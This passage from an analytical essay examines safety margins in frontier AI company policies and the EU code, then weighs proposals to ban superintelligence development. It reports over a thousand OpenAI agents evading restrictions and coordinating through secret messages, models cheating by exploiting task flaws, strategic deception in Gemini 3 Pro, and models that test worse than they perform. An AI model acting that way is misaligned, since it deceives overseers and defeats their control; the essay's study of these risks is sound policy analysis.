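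A large safety margin is also a greater burden in AI than in toxicology. A food manufacturer can often use a hundredth of the harmless dose, or a different additive. For an AI developer, a margin of 100 would mean acting about two years earlier at the recent rate of progress. A developer that cannot act that early will want a smaller margin, and without a measured error distribution nobody can show that the smaller margin is inadequate.

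A safety margin set by judgment is most useful when harm tends to appear first on a small scale, as with fraud or routine hacking, because experience can correct the margin. It still gives some protection from measurement errors when the risk is a sudden catastrophe, but a developer can't honestly call it conservative, because that would require knowing something about the errors it is supposed to cover.

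### Limits that need no capability forecast

A developer can instead keep a safety margin in something it can count, such as the number of users, the tools a system can reach, or the number of copies running at once. Suppose every user has the same unknown chance of misusing a system, and one person's misuse doesn't affect another's. Cutting the number of users from 1,000,000 to 10,000 then reduces the expected number of misuses a hundredfold, whatever that chance is. The expected number falls from 1 to 0.01 if the chance is one in a million, and from 1,000 to 10 if it is one in a thousand.

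The developer knows the size of the reduction without forecasting the model's capabilities, but not how much risk remains. Ten misuses may be tolerable if each is a case of fraud, but not if each could start a pandemic. Limits on users also don't constrain someone who steals the model's weights.

Limits on tools work in a similar way. A model with no internet access can't attack a distant computer itself, though it can still advise someone who does. The limit only helps if it holds, so the developer of a very capable model would need to show that the model can't break out. This is also a claim about capability, but it's narrower than a claim about every kind of harm, and the developer can test it directly.

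Governments could also limit the computing power used to train a model, which a developer can calculate before training begins. This limit becomes less protective as developers learn to get more capability from the same computing power. METR was confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in computing power. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a limit set with a tenfold margin would lose that margin in a little over three years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would still need a forecast of capability to decide how fast.

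## Safety margins in company policies and EU rules

AI companies began to write safety margins into their policies in 2023. Some of the early margins were numerical, and several used effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. The numbers have since disappeared from the policies. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), now calls for a margin but lets each developer choose its size.

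| Margin | Measured in | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's buffer, 2023 | Effective compute | 6 times | Ended October 2024 |
| Anthropic's testing interval, 2023 | Effective compute and calendar time | 4 times, or 3 months | Became 4 times or 6 months in 2024; absent from the July 2026 policy |
| OpenAI's testing interval, 2023 | Effective compute | 2 times | Ended April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Scores on the company's own tests | No stated size | In use |
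| EU safety margin, 2025 | Whatever the developer chooses | "Appropriate" | Applies to companies that sign the code |

### Buffers and testing intervals

Anthropic explained its margin in the most detail. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, and promised to pause training if a model reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready. But a model can reach a new level between two tests, so Anthropic designed its tests "to trigger at slightly lower capability levels than those we are concerned about". It planned to run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the trigger and the level of concern.

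A model that scores just below the trigger may have four times the effective compute by the next test, which leaves a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before the level of concern. Anthropic wanted this remaining margin so that training could continue during testing. If a run uses computing power at a steady rate and reaches the level of concern after three months, the last 1.5-fold increase takes one month.

Anthropic allowed for part of the elicitation gap separately, by counting a model as ASL-3 if it could do the dangerous task after further training and tooling for less than 1% of the original training cost. Any other error had to fit within the remaining factor of 1.5.

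The company chose these figures itself, with advice on the policy from ARC Evals, the group that became METR. The only reason it gave for choosing six was that six is larger than four. It gave no measurements of how performance on a dangerous task changes with effective compute, so nobody could check that a test triggered at a sixth of the dangerous level.

Anthropic later more or less conceded this. It explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it removed the buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It also lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because quarterly testing had kept teams from testing as thoroughly and improving their methods as much as they otherwise could.

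The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the fourfold interval as a screen. A model needed a full assessment if its effective compute had increased fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no way to measure those improvements. In place of the buffer, staff had to argue that the model was far enough below each threshold and informally forecast the next round of results. The chief executive and a designated officer then decided whether the distance was enough.

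By July 2026 Anthropic had also dropped the fourfold screen. It now assesses its models in regular Risk Reports, and adds an analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. It still words its thresholds with some caution. The threshold for misaligned AI applies once it is "plausible" that a system could carry out catastrophic sabotage, so a developer has to start making its case well before anyone has shown that the system can.

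OpenAI chose a shorter interval but set no buffer. When it released its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, it promised to evaluate frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted in Zvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI dropped the fixed interval when it rewrote the framework in April 2025, and now ties its testing mainly to deployment. Before a release, it runs a set of tests, having fixed in advance the scores that indicate the model may have reached a threshold. If a model reaches those scores, staff consider further evidence, such as expert attacks on the model and outside evaluations, and make an overall judgement.

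In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It has since relied on alert thresholds, scores on early warning tests that indicate a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. Google sets these scores and can change them if progress speeds up, but it doesn't state how far below the critical level they lie. The hacking results described earlier suggest the gap is wide in at least one case, since Gemini 3 Pro set off the alert but failed all the harder challenges.

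### SaferAI's criticism

SaferAI, a French organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, preferred OpenAI's twofold interval to Anthropic's fourfold one. It cited in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, which researchers had seen emerge fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. SaferAI thought another ability could conceivably change the risk within a threefold increase or less.

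The example only partly supports the criticism. If an ability emerged over a fivefold increase, tests at fourfold intervals would always include at least one during the rise. If it emerged over a threefold increase, and the rise was equally likely to start at any point between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a test falling during the rise would be ln 3/ln 4, or about 79%. Tests at twofold intervals would always include at least one during the threefold rise, but perhaps so early that the result looked harmless.

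An ability that emerges this fast is a bigger problem for the buffer. If the ability appears over a threefold increase, a model at a sixth of the dangerous level shows no sign of it, so a test for it can't trigger there, whatever score the developer chooses. The developer would need a different warning sign, such as a simpler skill that reliably comes first.

Anthropic's closest reply is that it tests less often because frequent tests had crowded out better ones. This is a reasonable point about a team with limited time, but it doesn't address abilities that appear between tests. Anthropic had allowed for this problem in its 2023 policy, where it wrote that higher levels might require tests at every doubling of effective compute or a more conservative buffer.

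### The EU requirement

The EU code is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to meet their duties under the AI Act. In *AI Act Documents*, an online edition of the text, the chairs who led the drafting describe themselves as independent experts appointed by the European Commission.

A company that signs must divide each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control, into tiers based on what a model can do. As METR notes in its comparison of policies, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.1 requires it to include a safety margin in that decision. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

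- the sources of the risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example if testers failed to draw out what the model could do, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, for example if someone finds a way around them.

This covers more than Anthropic's buffer, which mostly allowed for growth during training. The reference to past accuracy is especially useful because a company that takes it seriously has to compare its earlier assessments with what happened, and so starts collecting the errors needed for a validated capability model.

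But the code specifies no number, common unit or required level of confidence. Two companies with identical test results could choose margins of 1.5 and 15 and each call its own appropriate, and a regulator who disagreed would have no basis in the text for calculating a different one. The drafters probably couldn't have done much better in 2025. Any figure would have had the same weakness as Anthropic's six, and it would have been harder to revise in a legal text.

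The requirement matters because, under Commitment 4 in *AI Act Documents*, signatories decide whether to continue developing, selling or using the model based on whether they judge the risk acceptable.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, partly to meet the code. The company undertakes to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk, and says it treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound. The framework does not specify the size of these margins, but it is a public summary, and OpenAI may have given regulators more detail. It lists no tiers for harmful manipulation because OpenAI considers the area too new, so there is no level from which to measure a margin.

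OpenAI's one example of a margin is that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it lacked direct evidence of this but couldn't rule it out.

### Precautionary classification

Precautionary classification is an unquantified safety margin. The developer acts once it can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, which normally happens before anyone can show that the model is above it.

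Anthropic made this a rule in 2024 and kept it in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". About a week after that version took effect in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company could no longer use tests of the kind discussed earlier to rule out that the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold, though it hadn't concluded that the model had done so.

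OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for hacking, again as a precaution. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out hacking capabilities at the next level, "Critical", in its Astra model. On 1 September it named Astra as its first model to cross that threshold, so by OpenAI's own later judgement, the capability it could not rule out in August was real.

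The margin depends on how sure a developer must be before it can say it has ruled something out. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, and using the interval METR published for Claude Mythos Preview, a developer that takes "ruled out" to mean 90% sure must act once the measured time horizon is within a factor of 1.8 of the threshold. The factor rises to 2.5 at 97.5% and 4.4 at 99.9%. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the confidence level it requires, so outsiders cannot tell which of these margins, if any, either company uses.

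A margin of this kind has an advantage over a fixed one because it grows when the tests get worse. A developer whose tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one must either add safeguards or improve the tests. This works only if the developer is honest about its uncertainty. An overconfident team will rule out too many threats, most easily those it has studied least.

Precaution is also far more disruptive at some levels than at others. Anthropic had already prepared its ASL-3 safeguards, so treating Claude Opus 4 as dangerous meant switching them on. It also had to show that the model didn't need the next level, ASL-4. If the company couldn't rule out a level for which it had no safeguards, the same rule would restrict deployment and further training.

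### How far capability moves between tests

To explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training runs use three times as much computing power and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute grows threefold in six months, which the old sixfold buffer would cover with a factor of two to spare. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, so a developer that tested only every six months could use up the whole buffer between tests.

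Researchers have measured how fast time horizons grow. In January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including one from AISI, put the doubling time at about four months. The slowest rate in the next table, a doubling every 207 days, is close to the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025. The last two columns multiply the growth by 4.4, the margin the earlier worked example required for measurement error alone when the danger level is known.

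| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Margin needed if tests are 3 months apart | Margin needed if tests are 6 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 9 times | 18 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 7 times | 12 times |
| 207 days | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 6 times | 8 times |

A sixfold margin in time horizon would have been just about enough at the slowest rate with quarterly tests, and too small in every other case. Anthropic's sixfold buffer was measured in a different unit, so this doesn't show that it was too small. At the fastest rate, changing from tests every three months to every six means the margin has to double.

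Anthropic could answer that a thorough test every six months has smaller errors than a hurried one every three, which would reduce the 4.4. At an 89-day doubling time, the better test would have to reduce it to about 2.1 to offset the three extra months of growth between tests. More long tasks and better elicitation might achieve part of that large reduction.

### Errors larger than the margins

Some measurement errors are much larger than 4.4. In June 2026 METR published three figures for the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figures differ because METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the task, in different ways. The lowest figure counts those attempts as failures and the highest counts them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust.

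The highest estimate of the model's horizon, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals 18 months of progress. Suppose the danger level is 100 hours and a developer keeps a sixfold margin, so it must act at about 17 hours. The model then passes if the 11.3-hour estimate is used and fails if the 71-hour estimate is used. Without a margin, it passes at 71 hours and fails at 270. In both cases the decision depends on the scoring rule, which none of the policies specifies.

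More testing of the same kind wouldn't remove this spread, because the three figures measure different things. Finding a flaw in the scoring program doesn't show that a model can do two weeks of ordinary engineering, so the low figure is fairer for some threats. But for hacking, finding and exploiting a flaw is the skill that matters, and for loss of control, a model's readiness to cheat is itself a reason for concern. A developer would have to decide how to count cheating for each threat before it saw the results, or it could pick the figure that let it proceed.

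ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, gave a similar result for a different reason. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard test harness, the software that presents the puzzles to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used features OpenAI designed to help the model manage what it keeps in its context.

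The puzzles don't test anything dangerous, but the same thing could happen with a test that does. The standard harness is the right choice for comparing companies, because every model gets the same help. The better harness matters more for a safety margin, because an attacker may build one too. The gap, expressed as a multiple, also depends on whether scores or shortfalls are compared. The second score is only 1.6 times the first, but the first is 37.3 points short of perfect and the second 0.1, a ratio of 373. A company that defined its margin as a multiple of a percentage score could make it look generous or tiny by choosing which to compare.

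### Costs and pressure to move the line

A safety margin makes a developer act while a model is probably still harmless, so a good one produces many false alarms. If horizons double every four months, a sixfold margin brings safeguards forward by about ten months. A company that releases a new model every two months would then apply safeguards to about five models that didn't need them.

The burden of a false alarm depends on the safeguards it triggers. Adding a filter is a fairly light burden, unlike stopping training for months. Filters block some legitimate biologists, although Anthropic lets vetted users through. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks, but a company would want some of that protection anyway to keep rivals from stealing its models.

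Under Anthropic's 2023 procedure for false alarms, if a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had created a safety buffer larger than sixfold and that the model was not close to dangerous, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. A false alarm would therefore delay training, but the company could not change the threshold without pausing first.

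Companies have moved thresholds since then. Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. In 2024 the company decided that these abilities did not require those safeguards and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. Google, as described earlier, revised its biology threshold after a model had set off the warning. Either change may have corrected a real mistake, but outsiders find it hard to tell, because a company that found its margin inconvenient would give the same explanation.

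A developer can also keep its threshold and, when a model fails a test, go back to an earlier stage of training, change the data and try again until the model passes. SaferAI warned that this may select for models that do worse in tests than in real use. It also pointed out that a model just below the threshold in every area may be more dangerous than one above it in a single area. Unless the buffers are very large, a model could pass every test and still pose that combined risk.

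The most recent case is the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if it determines that AI could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or that the pace of progress has doubled and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic also clarified in that version that a constant pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

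METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The estimate covers only well-defined tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, but it falls almost exactly at the threshold, and its range extends well to both sides. Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic would have had to show that it was below the threshold or act as though it had crossed it. Under the current wording, the threshold counts as crossed only once Anthropic determines that it has been. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards. This would restore a safety margin where its measurements are now least able to show whether the threshold has been crossed.

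## Prohibiting development until safety can be shown

A general prohibition would take such decisions away from developers by banning a class of AI development for everyone until stated conditions hold. No company could choose its own margin or move its own threshold. In November 2026, as Common Dreams reported, supporters Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that case-by-case regulation of frontier models is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They feared that companies would continue dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

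Anyone who drafts a prohibition has to settle five things:

- the scope, meaning what the ban covers;
- the trigger, a sign by which officials can tell that a project falls within the scope;
- the means of enforcement;
- the work that should go on during the ban;
- the release criterion, the condition that ends the ban.

### The main proposals

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter published in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. At least 71,390 people had signed by July 2026. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For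 Now*, by thezvi, reports that the organisers' polling found 64% of people agreed and 5% supported the status quo.

The Statement doesn't explain how a ban would work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. The coalition would also stop research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, but people could go on using current AI. The researchers admitted in 2025 that the political will for this did not exist, and it still doesn't. According to an essay in Common Dreams, President Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI after meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026 and agreed only to a channel for communicating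 about AI incidents.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would restrict the chips themselves rather than rely mainly on inspecting how people use them. Training a model requires operations that running a finished one does not. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training. Wesley Holliday, a co-author, told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that the pause might last about ten years. No government has adopted the idea.

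The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of these proposals before a legislature. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules.

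| | Statement on Superintelligence | MIRI's treaty | Hardwired pause | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Superintelligence | Large-scale training, and research towards superintelligence | Training of new frontier models | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI temporarily |
| Trigger | None given | Scale of training and type of research | Whether a chip can train frontier models | Capabilities for the ban, 10²⁵ operations for the pause |
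| Enforcement | None given | Verification among states | Control of chip production | Federal department, fines and prison |
| Work meanwhile | None given | Use of current AI | Use of approved models, and declared research at special sites | Writing the safety rules |
| Release criterion | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Development can proceed without the catastrophic risks | About ten years | Rules and staff in place for the pause, none for the ban |
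| Status in late 2026 | Open letter | Proposal | Working paper | In committee |

The bill will probably not pass soon. Both versions were still in committee in November, and bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress convenes in January. The Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, and Trump has said of superintelligence that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". The sponsors have some support inside the industry, including endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

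### What counts as superintelligence

A developer can calculate before a training run whether it will exceed 10²⁵ operations. Capabilities are much harder to regulate. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of their bill, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. By the time they unveiled the bill, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Current frontier models arguably meet the first definition already, but it's harder to argue that they meet the second. Neither definition specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert.

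The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Outside testers have found a propensity for strategic deception in Gemini 3 Pro, so a strict reading could outlaw a model that the public has used since 2025. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

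To apply such a ban, officials would have to test what a system can do, which they can't do until it exists. They would also face the elicitation gap when the department supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities, because tests that fail to find a capability can't show that it is gone. A limit on computing power avoids this problem, though someone still has to guess how much is dangerous. The treaty and the proposals for a hardwired pause rely mostly on more measurable triggers like this one.

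### The argument that there is no second try

Engineers have made most technologies safe partly by learning from failures. After an air crash, investigators find the cause and manufacturers correct the design. The central argument for a prohibition is that learning from failures may be impossible with superintelligence. If the first serious failure cannot be undone, nobody can learn from it, so developers must prove safety before building the system.

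The essay in Common Dreams makes a legal version of this argument. The law lets companies take risks because insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay for the harm afterwards. Nothing can pay for an existential catastrophe, so the author thinks only licensing, testing before deployment and a legal power to halt development would work. The essay proposes a licensing system, not a ban, which shows that the argument about irreversibility doesn't lead to a prohibition without further premises. It needs at least these:

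1. An AI system that developers might soon build could cause an irreversible catastrophe.
2. Earlier and milder failures would not teach people enough to prevent it.
3. Developers cannot tell where the danger begins well enough to stop just short of it.
4. A ban would give people time to learn how to show that the system is safe.
5. The ban would hold, and would not create a danger as large as the one it prevents.

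The first premise has the least direct evidence. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that three years after an open letter warned of runaway AI, "humans are still around", and US unemployment is 4.3%. This is evidence against predictions of disaster by 2026. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has built it, and the record would look harmless until the first catastrophe even if the danger were real. But if no experience could count against an argument, the argument needs other support, such as evidence about how capable systems behave when people try to stop them.

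The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence of that kind, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives it as a reason for the bill. But the attack also weakens the second premise, because people learned from the failure. More than a thousand of OpenAI's agents got round their restrictions and coordinated through tens of thousands of secret messages, yet people stopped them, investigators studied the messages, and OpenAI changed its procedures. A supporter of the ban could reply that these agents were caught because they were not very good at evading control, and that a more capable system might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. The second premise is therefore fairly plausible for a system that schemes, but much less so for ordinary hacking, where attackers try small targets first.

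The third premise is easier to defend, because capability forecasts and tests are so unreliable. But that unreliability also makes it hard to know what a ban can safely leave legal. *The Closing Window* (2026), which describes a plan much like MIRI's, would let people keep running existing systems because "these systems are not catastrophically dangerous", which is an inability argument. If that argument were wrong, governments would have to monitor how people run AI as well as how they train it, including on small clusters of chips.

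If the first three premises are true, developers should not build a superintelligence by trial and error. But it doesn't follow that they should stop developing every system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A ban on weaker systems adds a safety margin, and the size of that margin is as hard to justify as that of any other safety margin.

### When a ban would end

Critics object that there is no agreed test of when safety science is mature, so a ban could last forever. Each proposal sets a different criterion for lifting the ban, and none fully answers this objection.

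Scientific consensus has no fixed meaning. AI experts' estimates of extinction risk differed enormously in the forecasting tournament described earlier. Governments could define consensus more exactly, for example as nine in ten members of a named panel putting the risk of catastrophe below 1%. People could then check whether the criterion was met, but whoever chose the panel could largely decide the result. The Statement also requires consensus that developers *will* act safely, which depends on their honesty and security as well as the science. The public might also refuse even if the scientists agreed.

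The draft treaty would end the halt when development can proceed without the catastrophic risks. No technology meets that standard if it is read literally, so the parties would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

Other proposals would lift restrictions on a set date. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the hardwired pause would last roughly ten years. A date gives companies and rival states something to plan around, but the problem may still be unsolved by then.

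The bill's pause would end with an administrative step. Congress would at least know what it had to fund, but a department can hire staff and publish rules even if the science has not improved. The rules might then require proof that no developer can provide, which would in effect continue the pause. The superintelligence ban sets no condition for lifting it, though a later Congress could repeal it.

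Supporters can reply that a ban should last forever if nobody learns to build the system safely. This follows from the argument about irreversible failure, but only while the other premises remain true. Governments might be more likely to end a ban too early, once an economic or military rival seemed to be gaining. A law could combine a date with a burden of proof. The burden would fall on the ban's supporters if the ban lapsed after ten years unless governments renewed it, and on developers if it continued until governments lifted it. Since neither side may be able to prove much, how long the ban lasted would probably depend on the default.

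### Rivals and hidden training

A national ban wouldn't bind foreign developers. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the US government to seek such agreements but would not delay the domestic pause until they were reached.

How long the United States could stop development alone depends partly on how much Chinese companies learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models and copy methods American companies have already proven. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy, so the article concludes that moderate limits would shrink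 the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

This supports the case for a short pause, but does little to support a ban that lasts until scientists reach consensus. Even if Chinese companies lost every benefit of following the leaders and progressed at half their usual speed, they would close a gap of six or seven months in about a year. A long prohibition therefore needs either China's agreement or some way to keep chips out of China.

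The supply chain for AI chips makes an agreement easier to verify because a few companies dominate it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. Three firms make the high-speed memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors could track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't inspect. A factory for frontier chips is still too large and complex to build in secret.

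Chips that already exist are harder to control. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, estimate that training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. Anyone breaking the pause would have to disguise this as ordinary commercial use. But they say how long the pause could last depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose the job takes 300,000 chips today. If the number needed halved every year, about 300 would be enough after ten years. If it halved every three years, the job would still take about 30,000.

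Governments would therefore have to restrict not only chips but also research on efficient training, which is much easier to hide. They would also have to deal with advances in spreading training across many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are tiny by frontier standards, but the method weakens any rule that relies only on detecting large clusters. Inference-only chips would not solve the problem quickly either, because new chips usually take years to design and longer to displace older ones.

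States might still have a reason to cheat even if others would eventually catch them. In the English version of their article, in Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues answer that states play a repeated game, so a state that breaks the agreement gains now but loses later when the agreement collapses. Suppose a state gains 5 once by cheating, then loses 1 every year from the following year. If its government values each year's losses at 90% of the previous year's, the later losses add up to 0.9/0.1 = 9, and it should comply. At 80%, they add up to only 0.8/0.2 = 4, and it should cheat. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that leaders in Washington and Beijing may not be patient enough.

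A more serious problem with this reply is that repeated games deter cheating because the victims can retaliate, but a state with a controllable superintelligence might be beyond retaliation. Trump has said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If that is right, other states would get no second try at enforcement after a successful cheat. They would have to detect the violation before the training finished, so the number of chips the training requires is crucial.

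### Authoritarian states

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This worry is reasonable if the ban binds only democracies, or if authoritarian governments are better at hiding violations. It is a weaker objection to an agreement that stops everyone, because the United States would give up its chance to build superintelligence in exchange for China doing the same.

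A supporter of the ban can also question whether it matters who builds superintelligence first if nobody can control it, since a democratic government would lose control just as surely as an authoritarian one. This argument fails if control is difficult but possible, because a careful developer might then succeed where a careless one would fail. People who think control is nearly impossible should therefore worry less about who is ahead than people who think it is only difficult.

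A prohibition could also concentrate power within the countries that adopted it. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would let officials disconnect a system from the internet or disable it, and that companies could forfeit intellectual property. A government could abuse these powers to punish a company that criticized it, though the same is true of many licensing systems.

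### What builds up during a ban

A ban on training doesn't necessarily stop companies from buying chips or finding better methods. When the ban ended, they could use everything they had accumulated at once, and AI capability might jump too quickly for any safety testing to keep up. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has warned of this risk from computing power left unused under an international agreement, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the risk among the ways a pause can backfire.

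The size of the jump depends on what the ban covers. The next table is based on a three-year ban and Anthropic's example of a year in which computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient.

| What the ban stops | Growth in computing power for training | Growth in efficiency | Possible jump in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 27 times | 27 times | 729 times |
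| Training and production of training chips | None | 27 times | 27 times |
| Training, production of training chips, and research on methods | None | None | None |

The figures in the first two rows are probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train with them, and researchers would find fewer good methods if they could not test them on frontier models. Even so, the bill's pause mainly restricts training and deployment, so a long version could be followed by a large jump. The jump after a hardwired pause would be smaller, because the stock of training chips would shrink as old ones went out of use.

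Governments could also end a ban gradually, such as by raising the limit on training threefold each year. This would work only if they could still enforce a limit after companies had waited years for permission to train. Gan's calculations suggest that an early pause can reduce risk even when developers catch up quickly afterwards, but they assume that the danger of each step rises in proportion to how fast developers take it. If danger rises faster than that, the rush after the ban could undo some of the safety gained during it.

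### Delayed benefits

A ban on development that leaves current AI in use gives up only the benefits that better models would have added, but those may be large. If better models would have led to a medical discovery in the third year of the ban, people whom it would have saved may die before the ban ends, and nobody can compensate them.

The earlier decision model gives a rough idea of what a long ban would have to achieve. It counted a year's wait as a loss of 1 and a disaster as a loss of 1,000. Ten years of waiting is a loss of 10, so the ban is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. If the chance was 1%, the ban would have to remove all of it just to break even. If it was 10%, the figure in the treaty drafters' argument, the ban would break even by removing a tenth of it. With these numbers, a ten-year ban makes sense only for people who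 think the risk is fairly large, though a one-year wait can make sense even for people who think it is small.

The hardwired pause reduces some of these costs because companies could run approved models cheaply. Some chips would have a model's architecture and weights built into their circuits. One disadvantage for safety is that a developer presumably couldn't correct a fault in such a model by retraining it, and would have to add filters or replace the chips.

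### Whether safety science needs stronger models

All of this assumes people would learn something during the ban. If nobody does, and computing power stays fixed, a pause only adds exposure to the risks of models already in use, as Gan shows. Some researchers think safety science advances mainly by studying and using the most capable models, and that a ban would therefore stop the research it was meant to make time for.

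In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study that supports part of this view. Automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research tasks, mitigated all ten of the failures the study targeted. If AI can do such work reliably, a safety team could try far more ideas than people could alone.

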